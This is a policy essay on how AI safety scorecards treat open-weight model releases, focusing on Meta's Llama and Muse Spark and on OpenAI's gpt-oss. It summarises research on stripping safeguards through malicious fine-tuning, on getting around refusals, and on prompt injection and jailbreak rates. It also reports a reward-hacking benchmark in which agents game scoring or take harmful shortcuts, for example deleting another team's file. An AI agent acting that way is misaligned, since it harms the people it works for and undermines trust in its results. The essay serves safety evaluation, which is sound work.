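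The domain had changed since July. The Institute had dropped two tests of resistance to attack because it couldn't repeat them on new models, and added the tests from the Center for AI Safety. OpenAI had replaced its flagship with GPT-5, and two reviewers had joined the panel. GPT-5 came second of eight on the new tests, so those tests alone probably don't explain the decline.

Concern about users' mental health is a more plausible reason for OpenAI's lower grade. The Institute advised OpenAI to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide linked to AI, and to treat alleged victims less adversarially, but its advice did not mention open weights. Anthropic, which had released no weights, also fell one step in Current Harms, partly because it had begun training on users' conversations by default. In 2026 OpenAI's grade rose from C- back to C, although its open models were still available.

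In December, the Institute advised only Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights. DeepSeek and Z.ai also had flagship models with open weights, but the Institute gave them more basic advice, such as publishing a safety framework. This suggests the Institute paid particular attention to Meta's openness, though Meta still outscored DeepSeek and finished only 0.02 points behind Z.ai.

Meta's release policy is now much like OpenAI's. If the Institute applies its rule consistently, it will list Muse Spark Open as non-frontier too. A good grade for Meta in the next edition would then be weak evidence that the index treats open developers fairly.

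### How small an effect could these grades reveal?

DeepSeek's score has moved a lot for reasons other than open release. Its flagship was open in all three editions that graded it, yet its score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 in December 2025 and fell to 0.47 in 2026. The rise came when the Future of Life Institute began giving reviewers background on Chinese regulation. That may have helped DeepSeek, but the Institute kept the background in 2026. Swings this large would easily hide the roughly 0.1 points that the fine-tuning indicator could have taken off a company's score.

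More editions provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the Institute has graded many of the same companies with many of the same reviewers. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell have served on all four panels. If any of them consistently dislikes open release, that opinion has entered the data four times. The Institute could also use this overlap to remove the effect of changes in the panel, by publishing the average of only these four reviewers' grades.

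Companies with open flagships do not always score below companies with closed ones. The grades also make a very large penalty for openness unlikely. If openness lowered a company's overall grade by a full letter, Z.ai would have to be about a letter grade better than Alibaba in every other respect to match its grade, and nothing in the evidence suggests that. The results are compatible with a penalty of 0.1 or 0.2 points, or with no penalty.

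The Institute could get a better answer without waiting for more companies to change their policies. It could write two versions of a file about an imaginary company, differing only in whether the flagship model's weights are public, and ask randomly chosen reviewers to grade one version each. With enough reviewers, the difference in grades would measure the combined effect of the written criterion and reviewers' own views about openness.

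## Should a safety grade count open release at all?

A safety grade should probably count the release of a model's weights, but only if the model would be dangerous without its safeguards. Supporters and critics of open release agree on most of the facts, but disagree about how much a release adds to the harm people could already do and whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. Test results from 2026 don't settle the matter, since closed models got both the best scores and the two worst in one set of tests.

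### What a developer gives up

The main argument for counting open release is that developers have less control over a model once they release it openly. When people find a fault in a closed model, its developer can repair it or take it offline, as OpenAI did when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that people download from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month. If somebody found a serious fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a better version but couldn't recall the old one.

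The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a company needs control over access to monitor or ban users. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a fix reaches only the copies whose owners install it, so a flaw in a popular model can persist in many products. People who hold the weights can also remove the model's safeguards.

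A company also can't take back a model's weights once it has released them. If it doesn't know how dangerous a model is, holding back the weights for a while is the easier mistake to correct, because it can still release them later. Whatever its reasons, Meta started by withholding Muse Spark's weights.

There is some evidence of actual harm from open models. Casper and colleagues report that altered open models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. But those are image generators, whereas the scorecards mostly examine large language models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* acknowledges that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, and warns against treating this as evidence of safety. The absence of such misuse is some evidence about the safety of models already released, but very little about the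 safety of stronger ones.

Tse and colleagues' views deserve attention because Z.ai, whose flagship model is open, wrote the framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organization. They recommend stricter danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones, which an open developer might be expected to oppose. They make an exception for the risk of losing control of a model, because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it. If they are right, a scorecard has little reason to count openness against a company under a heading like Existential Safety.

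### How much risk does a release add?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, accept that nobody can recall released weights or easily monitor their use. They argue that this doesn't show how much harm a release does. For that, researchers need to estimate its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what closed models and older tools such as web search already create. An open model that repeats facts anyone can find on Wikipedia adds little danger, however alarming the facts are. (One of the 25 authors, Joelle Pineau, worked at Meta.)

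They ask researchers to do six things:

1. Name the threat and the likely attackers.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of the added risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against it.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't establish on its own that open models make society less safe.

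Their method doesn't always favor openness. They judged the marginal risk low for finding weaknesses in software, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use AI too. But they found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce, and they saw no good way to stop this.

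This reasoning suggests that Meta added little danger by releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. Anyone who wanted a capable open model for a bad purpose could already download a DeepSeek model comparable to one of OpenAI's best, and Llama 4 performed worse than people expected. But the Future of Life Institute's fine-tuning indicator doesn't account for what was already available.

The answer also depends on the comparison, since a model may add a good deal of risk compared with a search engine but almost none compared with an open model released last month. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that a closed model is safe, because its safeguards may be poor. They concede that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen dangers. A grader can use it to see that a deduction needs justification, but not to decide how large the deduction should be.

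### Small risks add up

The most serious objection to relying on marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose each of ten releases raises the risk of a given type of attack by 5% over the previous level. Each developer can truthfully say its own model made little difference, yet the risk ends up 63% higher. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends setting a tolerable level of risk first, then measuring each addition against it.

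In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers judged the marginal risk of releasing the company's own gpt-oss models to be small. They added that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could bring open models to a dangerous level even if each one added little risk.

Judging releases by marginal risk also divides responsibility unevenly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the strongest protections against biological misuse are in a handful of closed models, and that these protections offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are freely available. That is a good reason to worry about the first such open model, but every later developer can cite that model as proof that its own release changes nothing.

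SaferAI took points off Meta's 2025 framework for its "uniquely enable" condition, which would let a company excuse a dangerous model just because attackers have other options. A scorecard could treat open release the same way, by setting a fixed limit on acceptable danger and using marginal risk to judge how much a particular company contributed.

### The open letter and its critics

In July 2026, the argument about open weights became a dispute over government policy. Kimi K3, an open model from a Chinese company, had come close to the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some American officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open models. On July 24, technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).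 It had 235 signatories by August 2, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Meta, Google, OpenAI and Mistral signed it, but Anthropic did not.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control and altered versions are hard to trace. They argue that openness also makes AI safer. Outside researchers can examine open models, find weaknesses and develop protections. Organizations can run the models themselves and keep control of their data. Relying on a few closed models, they say, creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology in very few hands.

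Some of these benefits belong in a safety grade more clearly than others. Outside scrutiny belongs there because it can reveal dangers the developer missed or didn't mention. Casper and colleagues note that releasing DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Private use arguably belongs too, and the Future of Life Institute already gives credit for it. Lower prices are a benefit but not a safety practice. Preventing concentrated power is harder to classify, because concentrated power could be very dangerous, but no single release does much to prevent it.

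Outsiders can scrutinize open weights, but Kapoor and colleagues warned that weights alone don't reveal what data a company used or how its products affect people. Meta released the weights for Llama 4, for example, and still received a low transparency score from Stanford.

The letter mainly argued against banning open release. A company that gets a lower grade can still release its weights, and customers can still use them, so a reader could fully accept the case against a ban and still think that a scorecard should record the risk.

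In a reply Anthropic published on July 27, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed that open models widen access and give customers more control. But he rejected the claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He was most worried about biology, where an attack might come quickly while defenses take years to organize.

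Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products that use open ones. Still, graders can use Amodei's proposal to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, so that the results can show whether an open model is riskier. A scorecard that followed this advice would consider open release without automatically deducting points for it.

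That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defense that works against one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He also says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", but SaferAI's published criteria don't deduct points for doing so.

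Hugging Face's experience shows that an open model can help a defender, but few organizations have as many AI engineers. The attack came from a closed developer's own test, so keeping weights closed doesn't prevent every serious accident.

### What the 2026 tests found

*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, offers some evidence on whether open models behave worse. It opened to the public on December 1, 2026, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent fools the scoring system or takes a harmful shortcut instead of doing its task properly. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using.

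The following figures come from Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Weights | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | Closed | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 14.1% |
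| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | Closed | 62.8% |

At least nine of the 16 closed models did better than the best open one. But Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than all four open models, so this benchmark doesn't match the headline claim in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) that open models fared worst. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest scores, where lower is better. As in the AI Safety Index, much of the apparent advantage of closed models may come from a few companies.

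The figures are also imprecise. Gray Swan's range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8%, and four open models are too few to represent all the other open ones.

Models rank differently depending on the hazard tested. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from a family that Nvidia has generally released with open weights, did very badly. It was also the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's public contest in November, where 11.4% of attempts against it succeeded, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra.

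Closed models also differ in how well they resist misuse. In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success with GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also reports that four closed models differed widely in how well their safeguards held.

Neither Gray Swan's front page nor Faisal's article gives a result for a Meta model. Faisal doesn't name the four open models in the reward-hacking test, so Muse Spark Open could be one of them.

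Gray Swan tests how a model behaves, not how its developer releases it. If OpenAI published the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra tomorrow, the model's score would still be 0.8%, although people could then alter the model. A Gray Swan score therefore can't show whether releasing a model was safe or whether the release made it worse.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that comes closer to measuring the effect of release. The company runs open models on its own computers without separate safety filters, but tests closed models through their developers' services. An open model that relies on filters will therefore do worse, even though the index doesn't deduct points for openness itself. Models also earn points for answering harmless requests, so a model can't get a top score by refusing everything.

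This method shows how the model would behave for a malicious user, who would leave out the filters. It is a weaker guide to the version a hospital would run, since the hospital can add its own controls, as Mistral has argued. It also doesn't cover everything people could do to the weights after release.

*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a broader comparison, found that open and closed models were similar in safety overall, but open models were notably worse on biological risks. If that pattern still holds, a single deduction for openness across all kinds of harm would be too crude.

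### Why capability matters

Removing the safeguards from a weak model doesn't make it much more dangerous. The Combating Terrorism Center argues that, for terrorism, a model's capability sets the upper limit of the threat, and how readily it complies with requests matters only within that limit. Muse Glimmer is therefore less of a concern than Muse Spark Open, which is 27 times its size. If Muse Spark Open is as capable as the original, which Meta rated "high risk" without safeguards, a grader has good reason to ask what happens when people use it without them.

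Tse and colleagues would base scrutiny of an open model on how it compares with the best closed ones. An open release that surpassed them would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one at the same level would need standard tests, and one far behind would need only light measures. This would spare small developers from rules written for the largest models, and it would also benefit Z.ai whenever its models trail the leaders.

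Open models can go from harmless to worrying with little warning, because they aren't far behind closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the cyber capabilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 where those of the best closed models were about half a year earlier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK institute estimated the gap at four to seven months. So once a closed model acquires a dangerous skill, graders may have only a few months before an open model has it too.

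For the same reason, Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 finding of low marginal risk for one kind of cyberattack can't settle the question now. They expected such judgments to change as models and defenses improved, and in making their own, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.

The Future of Life Institute takes capability into account only roughly. Its fine-tuning indicator focuses on flagships, so it compares a model with its developer's other models rather than with the best models from all developers. Meta says Muse Spark Open is stronger than any earlier American open model, including Llama 4. If the Institute lists it as "non-frontier", Meta will, oddly, get a better entry for releasing a more capable model.

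### Grading a company or estimating a risk

A scorecard can grade how carefully a company behaves or how much danger its models create, and the two grades may differ even when both are correct. For example, a motorcycle maker may test its brakes more thoroughly than any car maker does, but its customers will still have more fatal accidents.

A grade for safety practice should depend on what the company controls. The Combating Terrorism Center considers it fairest to judge a model by its guardrails, because developers can test and improve them between releases. An open developer can't control what people do with downloaded copies, but it decides whether to publish the weights. A grader can ask whether the company tested the model as an attacker might use it, compared it with models already available, and decided beforehand what level of danger would rule out a release.

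By that standard, Meta deserved criticism over Llama 4 even if the release did little harm. The Centre for Future Generations noted that Meta published the weights without any public assessment of the model against its own safety framework. Meta might have been right that the risk was small, but it gave outsiders no assessment to check. The omission would have been less serious, though still a failing, if Llama 4 had been closed, because Meta could then have corrected a mistake.

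An estimate of total risk has to include much that isn't the company's fault, such as how many people can run the model, how well hospitals and governments can defend themselves, and what other companies have released. A careful developer with a very capable open model could create more risk than a careless one whose model is too weak to help an attacker much. Marking down the careful developer's practices because of that extra risk would hide how differently the two behave.

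SaferAI's ratings of written promises come close to grading practice alone. Most of the Future of Life Institute's indicators also concern practice, but the one on fine-tuning records whether a flagship model's weights are public, regardless of what the company did before publishing them. A company that tested its model for months before releasing the weights would get the same entry there as one that released them without testing, though the two would be graded differently under Risk Assessment.

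The Institute could instead publish this entry beside the grade, along with an estimate of what the model can do without safeguards. A company choosing a supplier might care mostly about the grade, while a government preparing for biological attacks would probably look at the estimate first.

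## What could Meta have done while releasing weights, and did it?

Meta could have taken most of the precautions that graders look for and still released its weights. For Llama 3.1 it took some of them, including two trials of whether the model helped people plan or carry out attacks. It published much less about Llama 4. Meta tested Muse Spark, a closed model, most thoroughly, but those tests did not include retraining the model to do harm, which is the most important test for an open release.

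### Precautions that work with open weights

| Precaution | What changes if the weights will be public |
|---|---|
| Testing without safeguards | Testers also need to retrain the model, because attackers can |
| Outside testing | Nothing |
| Filtering dangerous material from training data | The method is the same, but it matters more because users can remove other safeguards |
| Staged release | The company can reverse the early stages but not the last one |
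| Published risk report | It should come out before the weights do |
| Whistleblower protection | Nothing |

Few open developers report taking the technical precautions. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language models released in 2025, none of them Meta's. Six developers mentioned removing harmful material from their training data, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing what happened when someone tampered with the model. None mentioned a staged release for safety reasons, or training designed to resist tampering. The developers may have taken some of these precautions without reporting them.

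A staged release can be as simple as giving a small group access first. A developer can also let users run part of a model while keeping the rest on its own servers, though this slows the model down and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

OpenAI ran the tampering test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI researchers retrained the larger of the two models to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning skills and millions of dollars for computing but could not build a similar model from scratch.

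The researchers first rewarded the model for answering harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, while its capabilities stayed about the same. For biology, they then trained it on material such as lab protocols with deliberate errors, and taught it to search the web better. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges from security competitions.

OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had rated below its "High" danger level. A model rated High in biology could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than an open DeepSeek model with web access. It didn't beat o3 on any hacking test, and neither model could break into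 a simulated network without hints.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model stayed below High in both areas.

The study probably overstates how far gpt-oss was ahead of other open models, because the researchers didn't retrain those models too. But it may understate what an attacker could achieve, because the training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and an attacker could try training the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack, so it's hard to say what score would mean real danger. And OpenAI was judging a release that it wanted to make, though SecureBio's tests provide a partial check.

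Meta had the money and staff for a study like this, but one would have been unusual when it released Llama 4, four months before gpt-oss came out.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to make open models harder to misuse by keeping dangerous material out of their training data. They used a language model to list terms common in texts about risky biology, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. About 92% of the documents passed. In the strictest version, they discarded every flagged document, while in another they used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

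The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the risky biology but did about as well on general tests. They also withstood attempts to teach them the missing material, with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Their resistance was more than ten times greater than that of models protected only by safety training after the main training run.

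The method has a serious gap, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that it is given, for example in a scientific paper. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's processing of harmful topics, helped here. But none of their defenses stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it such documents.

It's also unclear how well the result carries over to a model like Muse Spark Open, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding good training data may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker, but nobody has established how much bigger.

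OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed about half of several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. The remaining half may have been enough to learn from. Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. It can remove a whole field of technical knowledge, but it does little to stop a model from being toxic. It can also make a model less useful for defense, since a model that knows nothing about hacking is of little use to people defending a network.

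Meta could have filtered Llama 4's training data, but it couldn't have relied on this study, which appeared four months after the release. Filtering might have reduced the risk without improving Meta's grades much. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers would have had to decide whether this partial defense counted as tamper-resistant.

### What Meta disclosed about three models

| | Llama 3.1 (open) | Llama 4 (open) | Muse Spark (closed) |
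|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety document | Section of a research paper | Model card of about 14 pages | Report of more than 150 pages |
| Chemical and biological risks | Trial with people found no significant help | Testing mentioned, no results | Detailed results, "high risk" without safeguards |
| Cyberattacks | Trial with 62 people, plus automated tests | Testing mentioned, no results | Detailed results, moderate risk |
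| Version without safeguards | Not reported | Not reported | Tested |
| Retraining for harm | Not reported | Not reported | Excluded |
| Outsiders' role | Experts helped with the weapons trial and red teaming | Experts consulted, no independent tests found | Several named organizations took part |
| First public access | Weights | Weights | Small share of Meta's users |

For Llama 3.1, Meta ran the kind of human trial that the Future of Life Institute couldn't find for any of the nine flagship models in 2026. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), 62 Meta volunteers, half of them experienced in hacking, attempted two simulated attacks. They used only the internet for the first and added Llama for the second. The model gave no significant advantage to either the experienced hackers or the others. Everyone used the model second, so practice should have made it look more helpful than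 it was. That makes the result a little more convincing than the design suggests.

To test whether Llama helps people plan chemical or biological attacks, Meta gave two-person teams six hours to plan a fictitious one. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama with web search and hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Experts scored the plans and found no significant difference between the two groups. Meta says it checked beforehand that the sample was large enough, but it doesn't give the number of teams, so outsiders can't judge how large an effect the trial might have missed.

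The Center for AI Policy, which promoted a licensing law for the most powerful models, credited Meta in *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) for running these tests voluntarily but argued that the company had tested the wrong version. It called the work "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system" because, as far as it could tell, Meta had tested only the model with its safety training in place. Researchers had earlier removed the safeguards from Llama 2 for $200.

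The Center inferred this from what Meta's paper left out, but the objection is good. If the model refused to help some of the teams with their plans, the trial would have underestimated how much it could help an attacker who had removed the refusals. Meta doesn't report how often the model refused.

The Center's article includes no reply from Meta. Six months later, Meta (2025) addressed part of the objection in its first safety framework, promising to design its tests around how it would release a model and how others might enhance its capabilities. It specifically mentioned tools that an attacker might add, but not retraining. Meta may have decided that Llama 4 wasn't advanced enough for the framework to apply, but it could easily have said that in the model card.

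Meta also released a separate filter, Llama Guard 3, with Llama 3.1. When it checked both questions and answers in English, it cut harmful responses by 86% but roughly doubled the number of harmless requests the system refused. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), the filter roughly halved how often the largest model complied with requests for help with cyberattacks. But the filter works only for people who choose to use it.

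According to an excerpt from ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies, Meta wrote in the Llama 4 model card that it regularly tried to provoke harmful answers and paid special attention to weapons, child safety and cyberattacks. Meta gave no results for the dangerous capabilities.

A year later, Meta published some results for Llama 4 Maverick as a comparison in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. On a test of practical virology, Maverick scored 26%, while Muse Spark scored 50% and Kimi K2.5, an open model from a Chinese company, scored 42%. On a multiple-choice test of risky biology, Maverick scored 86%, close to Muse Spark's 88%.

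The second test had been public since 2024, so Meta could have published its score when it released Llama 4. The virology result suggests the model was less useful to an attacker than its textbook knowledge implied. If Meta had similar evidence in April 2025, it lost marks by not publishing evidence that would have helped its case.

### What Meta tested for Muse Spark, and what it left out

Meta's testers used a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark for the most dangerous topics. This version hadn't gone through the training that aligns a model's behavior with the developer's rules, but it still refused some requests. The testers therefore also rewrote its instructions to get around the refusals. They gave the model 44 tasks that might hold up a real attacker and counted those on which its answers earned at least half of the available points:

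| Type of task | Muse Spark | Best open model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

These results are relevant to whether Meta could have released the weights, because an open model that Meta doesn't name did almost as well. An advocate of open release could argue that publishing Muse Spark would have added little risk. Someone more cautious could answer that both models were already too dangerous. Either way, a company should make this comparison before releasing weights, and Meta made it for a model it kept closed.

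However, the comparison leaves out what attackers could do with the weights. Meta didn't test malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that users wouldn't have the weights. It also gave the models no outside tools in these tests and acknowledged that the results were a lower bound. It postponed a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help experts develop new biological weapons until a future release made one necessary. These choices were defensible for a model available only through Meta's products, but they wouldn't be for one that anyone could download.

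Meta's best safety result also comes from its hosted product, which has extra protections, rather than from the weights alone. Meta AI refused 98% of the harmful requests in SecureBio's BioTIER test.

Meta says it filtered Muse Spark's pretraining data and credits this, along with safety training and other protections, for the model's strong refusals. The claim is hard to assess without knowing what Meta removed. Meta had said even less about its earlier models. The Center for AI Policy complained that Meta described Llama 3.1's training data only as coming from "a variety of data sources", and Stanford's scorers found no description of how Meta filtered Llama 4's training data.

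Meta also introduced Muse Spark gradually. It first gave early versions to a small share of its users, with protections against chemical and biological misuse switched on. After the full launch, it had six months to see how people used the closed version before it published the weights of Muse Spark Open.

The report is dated April 28, 20 days after the launch. That delay would have been a problem for an open release, because many people would already have had copies of the weights by then.

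Meta has continued to publish reports, with the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* on a version that reasons for longer, and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. It also promised further reports for versions that might carry different risks, and Muse Spark Open is clearly such a version.

### Which low marks did Meta have to accept?

Most of the marks Meta lost had nothing to do with releasing weights. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute advised Meta to strengthen its whistleblower protections, set measurable thresholds for danger and arrange audits of its safety framework, all of which a developer can do while releasing weights. Meta could also have published test results for Llama 4 and returned the Institute's survey in 2025 without changing its release policy.

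By a rough calculation, if Meta had earned a C in each of Risk Assessment, Governance and Information Sharing in July 2025, its overall score would have risen from 1.06 to about 1.58, from a D to a D+. That gain is about five times the amount by which the fine-tuning indicator would have lowered Meta's score later that year if reviewers had weighted all the indicators equally.

SaferAI's rating supports a similar conclusion. Full marks on its four criteria for oversight bodies and auditing would have raised Meta's July 2025 score from 22% to about 32%, almost level with OpenAI's. Meta could also have scored much better on Stanford's transparency index by documenting its data and computing power, as IBM did for its own open models.

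It would have been hard for Meta to release weights without losing some points. In 2025 it had no proven way to make safeguards that survive fine-tuning, so it couldn't realistically have satisfied the indicator that covers them. Scorecards also give credit for controls such as monitoring and banning users, and Meta could earn only part of that credit, through its own hosted products.

Meta could have closed the testing gap by testing a retrained version of Llama 4 before releasing the weights. But bad results might have prevented the release, because Meta's own framework ruled out releasing a model that gave significant help toward one of its listed attacks. An open developer can therefore avoid a low mark for careless testing, but testing carefully won't justify every release.

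### How to grade the care taken

The Future of Life Institute could replace its fine-tuning indicator with one that grades what a company did before a release. The new indicator could go under Risk Assessment and apply to open and closed models alike. Its grades might look like this:

- **A:** The company tested the model in the form an attacker could obtain, which for open weights includes a version retrained for harm. It compared the results with existing models, let outsiders check them and published them before the release. The risk stayed below a limit that the company had set in advance.
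- **C:** The company published useful tests but left out an important kind of attack, or gave outsiders too little information to check the results.
- **F:** The company released the model without publishing meaningful evidence about severe risks, or released it despite exceeding its own limit.

OpenAI would come close to an A for gpt-oss. Llama 3.1 might earn a C for its human trials, and Llama 4 might get an F for its missing results. Muse Spark might deserve a B as a closed model. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights with the same report, the grade should have been a C at best, because nobody had tested a retrained version.

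The extra requirement follows from what attackers can do with the weights, and a developer can meet it without closing the model, though a critic could call that difference a penalty for openness. Under the current indicator, by contrast, open developers have no practical way to do well.

Casper and colleagues report that there are no standard tests for tampering, so reviewers using the new indicator would have to compare companies that had run different tests. A company could also choose tests it expected to pass, or add a shallow safeguard that passes a known test but wouldn't stop a determined attacker. Outside testers could reduce this problem if they chose the attacks themselves and were free to publish what they found.

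The cost could also be unfair to small developers, who may not have millions of dollars to attack their own models. The Institute could excuse a model that is plainly too weak to be dangerous even after retraining, but not one that is merely no more dangerous than its rivals.

Muse Spark Open would be a good model to try this on. In its 2026 framework, Meta promised to assume that attackers can retrain any model whose weights it plans to release. A reviewer could ask Meta for the results of testing the model under that assumption, and for the score at which it would have withheld the weights.
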